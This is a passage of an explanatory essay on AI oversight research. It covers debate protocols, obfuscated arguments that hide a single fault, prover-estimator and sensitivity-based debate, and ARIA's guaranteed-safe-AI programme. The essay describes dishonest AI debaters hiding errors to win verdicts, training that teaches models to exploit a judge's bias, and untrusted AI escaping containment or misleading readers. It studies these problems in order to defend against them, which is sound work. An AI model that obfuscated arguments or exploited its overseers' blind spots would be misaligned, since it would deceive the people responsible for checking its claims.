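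They also considered whether an argument's origin would reveal that it was dishonest. A dishonest argument isn't the real reason anybody believes its conclusion, but an honest argument may not be either. A physicist often reaches an answer through intuition and shortcuts, then has to build a different, longer argument for somebody who lacks them.

An expert might still sense that an argument is taking a strange route. In the comments on *Debate update*, one reader suggested holding a second debate about whether the argument was suspicious. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the expert's only reason might be having learned, from solving many problems, that such an approach tends to get messy. A layperson has no way to check that.

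### The judge's dilemma

The judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says that it probably has no faults and the other says that it probably has one somewhere. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and that if it is false, it has a single false step. The judge could follow one of these rules:

| Judge's rule | False chain | True chain |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it unless the opponent names the false step | Wrongly accepted | Rightly accepted |
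| Reject it if its length makes a fault likely | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected |
| Check 20 random steps and accept it if they hold | Wrongly accepted 98% of the time | Rightly accepted |

A dishonest debater wins under the first rule by making the fault hard to find. Under the second, an opponent can defeat any long argument with a complaint that requires no knowledge of the subject. Barnes told Filan that she was just as worried about dishonest debaters forcing a draw as about them winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless. The third rule is nearly as bad as the first. If the judge initially thought the chain equally likely to be true or false, finding 20 sound steps would raise the chance that it is true only from 50% to 50.5%.

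An opponent's failure to name a faulty step can be much stronger evidence if the opponent would probably have found a fault had there been one. If an able opponent with enough time would find 90% of such faults and doesn't find one, a 50% chance that the chain is true rises to 91%. When Barry Barish challenged LIGO's doubters to name a source of noise that careful work could not remove, some of them had spent years on the instruments, so their silence would have been much better evidence than that of a reviewer with an afternoon to read the proposal. In the hardest debates, the honest side can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a fault if there were one.

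The second rule is particularly harmful to ambitious research. The vaccine team's 0.118 already accounts for the chance that a step fails, but the evidence for that figure may be a long argument, and an opponent can always say there must be a mistake somewhere in it.

Which of the two errors a judge should risk depends on how much each one costs. Suppose a funder receives 100 long proposals that cost one unit each. In 10 of them every step is true, and each of those will return 50 units. Funding all 100 costs 100 units and returns 500, so a funder who can't tell them apart should accept them all. But this policy encourages people to write more proposals whose faults nobody can find, and funding them all loses money once there are more than 490 false ones for every 10 true ones.

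That feedback is stronger in AI debate, because developers would use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters. If obfuscated arguments win, training will produce more of them. Wrongly accepting an argument that a powerful AI system is safe could also do far more harm than a failed research grant.

### Arguments that a random check can test

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if opening branches at random would probably expose a fault. This can happen if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion is correct unless it contains many faults.

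Suppose a conclusion rests on 1,000 separate measurements and would still hold if fewer than 300 were wrong. If the conclusion is false, at least 300 measurements must be wrong, and the chance that 20 random checks miss them all is about 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. In a chain of 1,000 steps with a single fault, 20 random checks would miss the fault 98% of the time.

A debate might still help a judge with arguments too large for an unaided person, but only if the arguments were small compared with the computing power used in training. Barnes and Christiano thought that debaters limited to polynomial time could establish only what lies in the complexity class MA (Merlin-Arthur), which contains the questions that a randomised checker can settle after reading a proof of manageable length. A commenter proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote each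 other's. The reply was that this would work only for arguments short enough to write down, though it was close to how people would probably run debates in practice.

Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions don't meet this standard. In their view, experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write a supporting argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts may have proved reliable over many cases that nobody could list in a debate. To supervise AI systems that know things in this way, they suggested finding either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find faults, or some other reason to trust what a system has learned from its data. Later protocols, including the one in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, require arguments that small errors can't overturn.

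### Whether such arguments are rare

Barnes admitted to Filan that the evidence for this was thin. She said that they had come up with several obfuscated arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at making them with practice, but had not robustly shown this by experiment. Nor had anyone systematically given the physics arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the mistakes, and a better physicist might have found some.

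Barnes later suggested, in the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that such arguments might often be hard to construct because the error has to be spread thinly over many steps. This is easy with prime factors, where the error could be at almost any number, but a lie about most subjects might soon contradict other things the debater has said. A co-author replied that weaker forms are common. For instance, an AI asked for the best holiday destination may give the best answer it has found so far while knowing that a longer search might find a better one. The co-author thought an opponent with more computing time could usually win these cases. Factoring is different because a search produces no partial answer before it finds a factor.

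In later experiments, judges mostly erred for simpler reasons. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates about the content of stories. In 67% of those errors, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained a decisive one. Only 9% of the errors, or about 1% of all debates, came from debates that an attentive judge would have found hard to follow.

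*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 logic-problem debates between AI models in which an AI judge got the answer wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, even though the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly.

These results make it less likely that obfuscation is the main cause of failure in short debates. They are weak evidence about long ones, because a quotation from a story or a step in a small logic puzzle is easy to find and check. The AI debaters were also much weaker than the systems that debate is meant to supervise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still lists obfuscated arguments as a problem for debate. It also describes a study in which AI models argued about computer code before judges who had never programmed, with mostly negative results. Code resembles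 the physics trees more than a short story does, since one wrong line can ruin a long program, but the poor results alone don't show that hidden faults caused them.

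## Debate protocols that reject fragile arguments

In the 2020 experiments, an opponent who knew that an argument was wrong could still lose because he could not say where the error was. Theorists have since designed two forms of debate in which he can win without finding the error. Both penalise arguments that a small error could overturn, including some true ones.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice, the prover, defends an answer to a question. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities and never has to point to a false claim. The debate goes like this:

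1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for each part, taking account of the answers to the parts before it. Together these imply a new probability for the whole claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, Bob pays her the difference. If it differs in the opposite direction, she pays him.
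5. Alice picks a part on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they argue about that part in the same way.
6. Once a part is simple enough, a human judge decides whether it is true. The last payment depends on how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer, and again on whether Alice predicted the direction.

Suppose Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0.8 and Alice says that is too high. If his probabilities for the parts imply only 0.5, she wins 0.3 times the stake for that round. She also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob thinks her answer is more probable.

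If Bob denies a true claim, he can keep giving false probabilities until the judge contradicts him, or he can start telling the truth partway through and contradict his earlier answers. Alice gains in both cases. The stakes rise each round, so catching him late can make up for what she lost earlier.

### Why false arguments earn nothing

Suppose that, in the dispute over a huge number's prime factors, Alice says there are none below its square root and splits that range into 1,000 parts. One part does contain a factor, but neither debater knows which, so under the older rules Bob had to guess which part to challenge.

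Now Bob can give each part a 0.999 chance of containing no factor. To make money, Alice has to find a part where this probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she picks a part at random and says "too low", she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero. She can't beat Bob's probabilities because she doesn't know where the fault is, even though not knowing used to protect her argument.

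Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove something similar for false arguments in general. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with not much more computing power than she has whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth. They construct this Bob by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities wherever Alice could exploit them. Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but developers would have to find him by training.

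The guarantee has other limits. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, because he must track every combination of true and false answers. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and 99 parts have more than 10²⁹. The proof also assumes Bob can use all of Alice's abilities, so it does not cover debates in which she is much stronger than he is. Finally, the guarantee applies on average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with lying on some of them.

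### Why true but fragile arguments lose too

Suppose Alice has a true argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. Bob can claim, without contradicting himself, that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is false, and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each step is only 0.001 too low, so Alice wins almost nothing when the judge confirms whichever step she picked.

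The table shows what Alice earns under the corrected rules if the argument has one level and the stakes quadruple each round. The opening payment is then at most 1/16 (0.0625), and the stake at the judge's decision is 1. In the second row, Alice's claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and 66 of them do.

| Alice's true argument | Alice earns if Bob agrees with her | Alice earns if Bob denies it consistently |
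|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, all necessary | 0.0625 | 0.001 |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and 50 are enough | 0.0625 | at least 0.26 |

Bob does better by lying about the chain and by telling the truth about the papers. To deny the majority, he has to say that at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers are wrong. His answer for at least one paper must therefore be off by at least 17/66, or about 0.26, and Alice can pick that paper.

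Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the second kind of argument stable, meaning that small errors in the parts do not overturn the conclusion. Their protocol has soundness (a defender of a false claim can be beaten) even without stability, but it needs stability for completeness (an honest defender of a true claim can win). So if nobody can find a stable argument, the protocol becomes less useful but should not start rewarding lies.

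The rules can't simply be more lenient toward long chains, because Bob's lie about the true chain is exactly what he would honestly say about a 1,000-step chain with one hidden fault. Raising the stakes a thousandfold each round, instead of fourfold, would remove his incentive to lie. But Alice's opening payoff would then be at most a millionth of the final stake, which is a very weak training signal.

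Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. For a large program, Alice might supply enough tests that the program probably works even if a few of them prove little. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If all the tests rest on the same misunderstanding of what the program should do, the vote can be unanimous and wrong. Safety here therefore depends on someone establishing independence by other means.

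### What the correction changed

In June 2025, the definition of stability required any error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in the parts. A majority vote can meet this condition if Bob's errors are unrelated, because a few scattered mistakes seldom change the result. But Bob can also make correlated errors. For example, he could claim a 10% chance that all 66 supporting papers are wrong and a 90% chance that all are right. He would then be off by 0.1 on every paper and on the vote, so the error in the conclusion would be as large as the errors in the parts.

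The same trick works against any argument whose conclusion depends on its parts, so no such argument could meet the old condition once Bob could link his errors. The corrected proof allows the error to grow by up to a factor ρ (rho) between the parts and the whole, and raises the stakes by the same factor each round. An honest Alice can then count on a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake, where d is the number of levels in the argument. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1/4,096. Long or fragile arguments are still possible in principle, but they quickly shrink the reward for honesty.

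### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had led the 2020 experiments, praised the technical work when the paper came out, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a bit misleading and pointed out that the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post. She had asked how to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might hide a fault.

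I think she is right about that question. If a mathematical proof needs all of its 1,000 lemmas, prover-estimator debate treats it much like a fake proof with one bad lemma. Yet a good mathematician may be able to tell very quickly whether any given lemma is sound. Barnes would like a protocol that recognises when debaters have this ability and lets them win with a long, fragile argument if they would have noticed any flaw in it.

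The new protocol still improves on ignoring suspicious arguments, because it lets an honest defender win by building a sturdier case. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done this if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

How often such a case exists is an open question. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant gave the example of whether the largest human is male. If a random man is even slightly more likely than not to be larger than a random woman, the answer is probably yes, and if he is slightly less likely, it is probably no. An argument that relies on that probability is therefore fragile when the probability is close to 50%. Another participant suggested measuring the problem by asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof hidden from the judge. This is a good test because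 it isn't clear what independent evidence would look like.

### Winning by showing that an argument is fragile

In October 2026, Jiawei Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, proposed simpler rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors in the parts. If it isn't, he picks one part at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice has to defend that part the same way. After d levels, a human judge rules on the remaining claim.

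In one of their examples, an AI agent defends an assumption in its social science research by citing the literature. If it claims that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption when no majority does, it must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Those make up at least a quarter of the papers it cited, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one by picking a cited paper at random. If it claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single wrong one would overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him reject the argument as too fragile.

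To measure this fragility, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a number from the theory of how many questions a computer must ask to settle a problem. Call a set of Alice's answers a sensitive block if her conclusion would change when all the answers in the set were reversed. Bob gives each answer a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

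ρ = the minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, where each tᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

Bob picks each part with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer.

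If an argument needs all n of its claims, each claim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is n. If the argument is a majority vote and Alice says two-thirds of the claims are true, the sensitivity is 4 for any n.

With d levels, the chance of catching a false conclusion in one debate is at least 1/ρ^d. Suppose there are five levels, each a vote on 99 papers or claims, and Alice says two-thirds of them are true, which makes ρ = 4. The full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, but Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in each debate. About 4,700 debates would give him a 99% chance of catching one.

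Bob only needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together. He doesn't need to know which of her answers are false, so hiding the fault doesn't help her. He also uses the same method whatever she does, whereas the Bob in prover-estimator debate has to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect the fixed method to make training more stable. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, rather than on average over many.

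An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every part correctly and has an argument whose sensitivity is within the limit at each level. The stability condition in the corrected prover-estimator paper is the same limit, so the new protocol handles the same arguments. It doesn't handle the long proofs that Barnes was worried about.

### Votes, chains and alternatives

Neither paper gives a formula for arguments in which some number of claims is enough, but one follows from the definition. Suppose Alice asserts *m* claims, and any *k* of them would establish her conclusion. At least *m* − *k* + 1 of them must be wrong to overturn it. If Bob gives each claim a weight of 1/(*m* − *k* + 1), every sensitive block weighs at least 1, and the total is:

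ρ = *m* / (*m* − *k* + 1)

The total weight can't be less than *m*/(*m* − *k* + 1). If the weights add up to T, a block of *m* − *k* + 1 claims weighs T × (*m* − *k* + 1)/*m* on average, and that average must be at least 1 because every such block must weigh at least 1.

| Argument | Claims asserted (*m*) | Enough for the conclusion (*k*) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, all necessary | 6 | 6 | 6 |
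| 50 of 99 papers, majority needed | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 66 of 99 papers, majority needed | 66 | 50 | 3.9 |
| All 99 papers, majority needed | 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Ten working routes, one needed | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The last row supports disjunctive reframing less than it seems to, because Alice gets the score of 1 by asserting that all ten routes work, and she must be able to defend whichever one Bob picks. If each route has a 10% chance, she can't honestly assert any of them, even though at least one may well work.

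Adding alternatives to the steps of a chain doesn't lower the sensitivity either. If a chain has four necessary steps, and Alice claims that three alternative methods would each work for every step, her conclusion is overturned only if all three methods for some step fail. The methods for each step form a separate block that needs a total weight of 1, so the sensitivity is still 4. Bob's chance of catching a mistake hasn't changed, because he is now looking for three false claims among 12 instead of one among four.

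The alternatives do make the programme much more likely to work. If each method has a 0.7 chance and they are independent, the probability that all four steps succeed rises from 0.24 to 0.90. Fractional block sensitivity measures how hard it is to catch a false argument by checking parts of it, not how likely the argument is to be false. To lower the score, Alice needs a programme that could still succeed if one step failed completely. If any three of the four steps were enough, the score would be 2.

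She can't lower it by grouping the steps. Six necessary steps in two groups of three have a sensitivity of 2 at the first level and 3 at the second, and Bob's chance of reaching the false step is still 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6.

### Why no protocol does better

Li and colleagues also prove that, if the best argument for a claim has a sensitivity of ρ at each of its d levels, no other protocol can check it with many fewer questions to the judge. They assume that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn the judge's answer to a question is to ask.

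Suppose an argument is a chain of 100 necessary steps, and Bob and the judge can check 20. However they choose, they will check some step at most 20% of the time. If that step is the false one, they will see nothing wrong in at least 80% of debates. For other arguments, the proof uses a sensitive block of claims that the checkers are unlikely to touch. Reversing the truth of every claim in the block changes the conclusion, but the checkers usually can't tell.

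They must be able to ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions to be right at least 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. With ρ = 4 and d = 5 levels, that is 819 questions. Li and colleagues' protocol would need about 2,400 debates, with one question each, to catch a false claim 90% of the time, so there is little room for improvement.

This is a strong result, but it applies to a checker whose only source of information is the judge. Anthony Tyson had built a better bar detector than Joseph Weber's, so he had his own evidence against Weber's gravitational waves and didn't need to pick steps at random. An opponent like him could still settle the matter with one question. The theorem also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different and that their answers have no known relation to each other. It applies to one particular way of breaking down a claim, so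 a claim with a fragile argument may also have a sturdier one that nobody has found.

Li and colleagues think further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption. Computer scientists have done this for programs whose code they can read, with dramatic results. Nobody can inspect human judgement in that way, so those methods probably won't carry over directly.

### Applying the test to the vaccine

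The vaccine team argued only that the programme is worth funding, since its 0.118 chance of success is above the break-even probability of 0.02. If the team used its six steps to argue that the programme will succeed, one failed step would make that conclusion false, so the sensitivity would be 6.

Suppose the six parts of that argument are claims that each step has at least a 0.7 chance of success, and that when the team is wrong about a step, the true chance is half what it claimed. The programme stays above break-even with two such mistakes but not with three, so four correct claims out of six are enough, and the sensitivity is 6/(6 − 4 + 1) = 2. If the programme isn't worth funding, at least three of the claims are wrong, so Bob has at least an even chance of finding a wrong one by picking at random.

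The argument also depends on the size of the prize, since a small enough prize makes the programme a bad bet even if all six estimates are correct. Adding the size of the prize as a seventh claim raises the sensitivity to 3. The prize gets a weight of 1 because an error there can defeat the case by itself, and the six steps get 1/3 each. Bob should therefore check the prize a third of the time and each step a ninth of the time.

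If a step could turn out to be impossible, not just doubtful, then one mistake can be fatal and the sensitivity of the six steps is 6 again. The team could try to bring it back to 2 by separately proving that no step is impossible, but that proof would have to cover all six steps, so it would be just as fragile. A funder also can't tell from the protocol whether an opponent has shown that a step is impossible or only doubtful.

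### Probabilities in a true-or-false model

Both protocols assume that every claim is either true or false and that a human judge can tell which, at least for the simplest claims. "The factory step has at least a 0.7 chance" does not fit that assumption well. It is false whether the chance is 0.69 or zero, but only a chance of zero would ruin the programme. The score of 2 comes from assuming a particular size of mistake, and the debaters would have to agree on that size before they started.

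Small mistakes in every step are even harder to detect. If each of the six steps really has a 0.52 chance of success, the programme falls just below break-even. All six of the team's claims are false, so Bob is certain to pick a false one. But the judge has to recognise that the true figure is 0.52 rather than 0.7, and there may be no way to tell for a step that nobody has tried before.

The test can even reward overconfidence. Suppose again that a mistaken step is half as likely as Alice claimed:

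| Chance she claims for each step | Overall chance | Mistakes needed to fall below 0.02 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.028 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.118 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 5 | 1.2 |

If Alice cautiously claims only 0.55, her argument is more likely to be true, but it counts as fragile under the test. She could make it count as sturdy by claiming 0.9 without any new evidence. The judge often can't spot an inflated estimate for a long shot, so Alice would have a reason to exaggerate.

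The probabilities in prover-estimator debate do not remove this difficulty. They describe Bob's uncertainty about claims that are already true or false, and the final reward compares his probability with the judge's yes-or-no answer. If the judge is wrong in the same direction on every question, both protocols will train the debaters to exploit the mistake. In the discussion of the prover-estimator paper, one participant worried about this kind of bias in AI safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

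### The first attempt at training

The main experiment so far on either protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator in debates about long reading passages. Both models started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). More capable AI models stood in for the human judge.

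After every training round, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers. After every fifth round, the prover learned by trial and error to find places where the estimator was wrong. This schedule roughly follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

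Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover usually lost and behaved almost as it had before training. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In one debate that Guan and Hou published, the prover's parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator could read the passage but still gave each part a probability near 0.5.

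Guan and Hou conclude that the difficulty is structural, because rewards that favour honesty in theory may not make a model honest in practice. They may be right, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. Models that can't split a claim into relevant parts can't play the game at all, and much larger models might be able to. The estimator also learned only to match the judge, without the payments to and from the prover that the theory relies on. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their debates were shallow and that they never tested whether a prover could hide a flaw, so the result is very little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

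Li and colleagues' paper is theoretical and reports no training. *debate with self play best of n optimization*, a note from an open project to study debate training, says that most public experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge, and that work on using it to train models is limited. The note raises the concern that on questions that are hard to verify, training will make models persuasive faster than it makes them accurate. An experiment on fragile arguments would need to give debaters both true and false chains of argument of the same length and sensitivity, and check whether the honest side learns to look for a sturdier argument or just loses.

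## Guaranteed safe AI: a research programme that needs three parts to work

If a human judge keeps making the same mistake, AI debate will train the debaters to exploit it. Guaranteed safe AI would rely on mathematical proof instead of a judge's opinion. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use the name for a family of proposals in which an AI system comes with a proof that it will behave acceptably, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it won't. They think testing alone can't justify that much confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

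### What each part does

The guarantee has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Suppose an AI system plans how much electricity each power station on a grid should generate over the next hour. The world model is a mathematical description of how the grid would respond. The safety specification sets a limit on the risk, perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout. The verifier tries to prove that, according to the model, the plan stays within that limit.

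Without a world model, the verifier could prove that the AI's plan never requires more than a station's maximum output, but not that the power would stay on. Without a specification, it would have nothing to prove. Without a verifier, the grid's operators would have to trust the AI's claim that the plan was safe. With all three, they don't need to understand how the AI works, because the proof is about its plan.

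The full guarantee is therefore a conjunctive case with three steps, though each step can succeed to different degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to 5 and specifications from level 0 to 7. A level 1 world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. A level 3 model is one that human experts have fully audited, and a level 4 model is one proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. A level 3 specification covers a few properties that are fairly easy to write down, while a level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in any situation. The verifier can also provide something weaker than a proof that failure is impossible, such as a proven limit on the probability of failure.

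### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a programme to build these parts, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A common language and platform for models, specifications and proofs | Broader in scope and fully funded |
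| AI that can use the tools | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled; the money went to the tools |
| Applications | AI products for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials | £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects |
| Wider aim | Agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs | Making society harder to harm |

The original programme made substantial progress before it changed. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, and nine application teams had funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

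In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing an organisation to receive the £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected nobody, because he now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. This left AI companies to carry out a step that had been part of the programme's own plan.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of physical applications. ARIA explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to release AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. But companies did so sooner than ARIA expected. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann (2026) adds in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* that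 timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

None of these reasons is that the world is too complicated to model, so the change doesn't prove the critics right. But ARIA also cancelled the round that would have tested their objection. The first-round teams will finish their projects, and Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

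### Modelling machines, bodies and people

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) mainly criticises the world model. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification, or mathematical proof of a system's properties, to show that the lander's software would not fail from its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

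Biology is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested proving that the risk from a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson thought this would require simulating a virus in a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model needs to be sound, not exact. A sound model never rules out something that could really happen. For example, it can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value.

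This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but a sound model can still be too permissive to prove anything useful. A model of a street might allow every pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 13 metres a second. The model is sound because nobody can run that fast, and an engineer could use it to prove that a slow enough car will keep its distance. A sound model of somebody reading a chatbot's answer might have to allow the reader to believe or do anything, and then nobody could prove that the answer was safe. One commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anybody would produce a sound model of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person, but it is difficult to find a set that leaves nothing out and is still small enough to be useful.

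They also argue that good world models must be possible, since an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must have one. This doesn't show that a model good enough for a guarantee is possible, because a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might propose, while the AI only needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's model.

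Even a good model will sometimes be wrong, and the guarantee weakens with time. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the grid model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in any hour. The proof can then guarantee safety with 97.6% probability over a day, but only 0.016% over a year. Writing a new proof every hour doesn't help, since the grid still has to stay safe for all 8,760 hours of the year.

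Ammann's better suggestion is to monitor the system and hand control to a simpler backup when the data no longer fit the model. If this catches 99% of the errors in time, the guarantee for a year rises to about 92%. This is an alternative route to the same goal, because the grid can stay safe even when the model is wrong. But it works only where there is a safe state to return to, such as a train coming to a stop. It wouldn't help with a chatbot's advice that somebody has already followed.

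### Writing down what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A specification could forbid an AI from giving advice it believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. They suggest easier substitutes. For example, one commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that advocates had proposed a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

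That substitute is a weaker goal. Proving that a machine can't make any sequence on a list is far easier than proving that it can't make anything dangerous. The proof would be worth having, but it wouldn't cover a new pathogen that wasn't on the list.

The problem remains even if the AI deals only with other software. In the comments on Dickson's essay, a supporter of formal verification distinguished proving that a program resists attack from proving that it never damages anything else. He could specify his own program's behaviour but couldn't see how to specify that it would never trigger an unknown bug in a database on the internet.

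Steve Omohundro, one of the approach's main advocates, replied to another sceptic that he was concentrating on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. If a database is proven free of a particular bug, for example, no program can trigger that bug. This approach requires proofs about everything an AI might attack instead of about the AI itself. The specifications are much easier to write, but the proofs show only that those systems are secure, which doesn't protect a person who acts on an AI's bad advice.

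Some of the disagreement is over social rather than technical questions. People have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. ARIA has funded six teams to work on such questions, but no proof can show that their answers are right.

### Proofs at a larger scale

Critics of formal verification can point to how much labour it takes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), a call for proposals, says that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, roughly 340 lines per person per year, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

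AI addresses this objection because it can search for proofs that a small, trusted program then checks. Max Tegmark, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, said that the checker could be as short as 300 lines of Python. The AI can be unreliable or even hostile, because the checker will reject any faulty proof. On a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose AI models wrote programs and proved them correct for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third.

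Those percentages don't show that AI can verify a whole operating system, because the models received finished specifications and a large system contains many interdependent parts. Ehrenborg also warns in *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* that the techniques behind AI's most impressive mathematical proofs don't carry over directly to software. Even so, this attack has weakened more than the others since 2024.

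Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he expected most of the difficulty to be in the models and specifications, where a proof checker can't detect omissions. A commenter on *Provably Safe AI*, an online post by Goldhaber and Omohundro, had seen the same problem in cryptography and feared that someone would prove a design safe and then discover that the proof, or its definition of safety, was wrong.

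Dickson also identified a step missing from the list of three parts. A buyer has to know that their machine is the one the proof describes, because a manufacturing defect or hidden modification could make a valid proof irrelevant. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists this as an unsolved problem. Grids, synthesisers and secure software all share this step, just as every route to an atomic bomb depended on the amount of material needed.

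### A new route or an easier goal

To judge the defenders' replies, it helps to ask whether the original goal could still be reached if the disputed step failed. A monitor and a backup controller may still keep the power on if the grid model is wrong, so they add another way to reach the goal. But if nobody can model human psychology, verifying a power grid doesn't make a chatbot safe. The grid project needs the same three parts but has a different goal.

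Secure software is an even easier goal, because a computer's behaviour is much easier to model than a grid's. ARIA's new projects range from protecting code on Android phones to containing AI agents. Containment comes closest to the original aim, since a verified barrier could limit what an untrusted AI can reach. Omohundro hopes that provably secure hardware will also limit an AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself. An AI behind such a barrier could still mislead the people who read its answers.

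The 2024 proposal allows graded guarantees, including proven limits above zero on the failure rate. This answers Dickson's complaint that advocates want proof of zero failures. Whether a weaker guarantee is enough depends on the use. A 1% chance that a machine overheats may be acceptable, but Dickson is right that a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is not much of a safety guarantee.

Lowering the goal is often sensible, as long as the defender also lowers the prize. Consider two projects with invented figures:

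| Project | Model | Specification | Proof | All three | Prize, as a multiple of cost | Expected value, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
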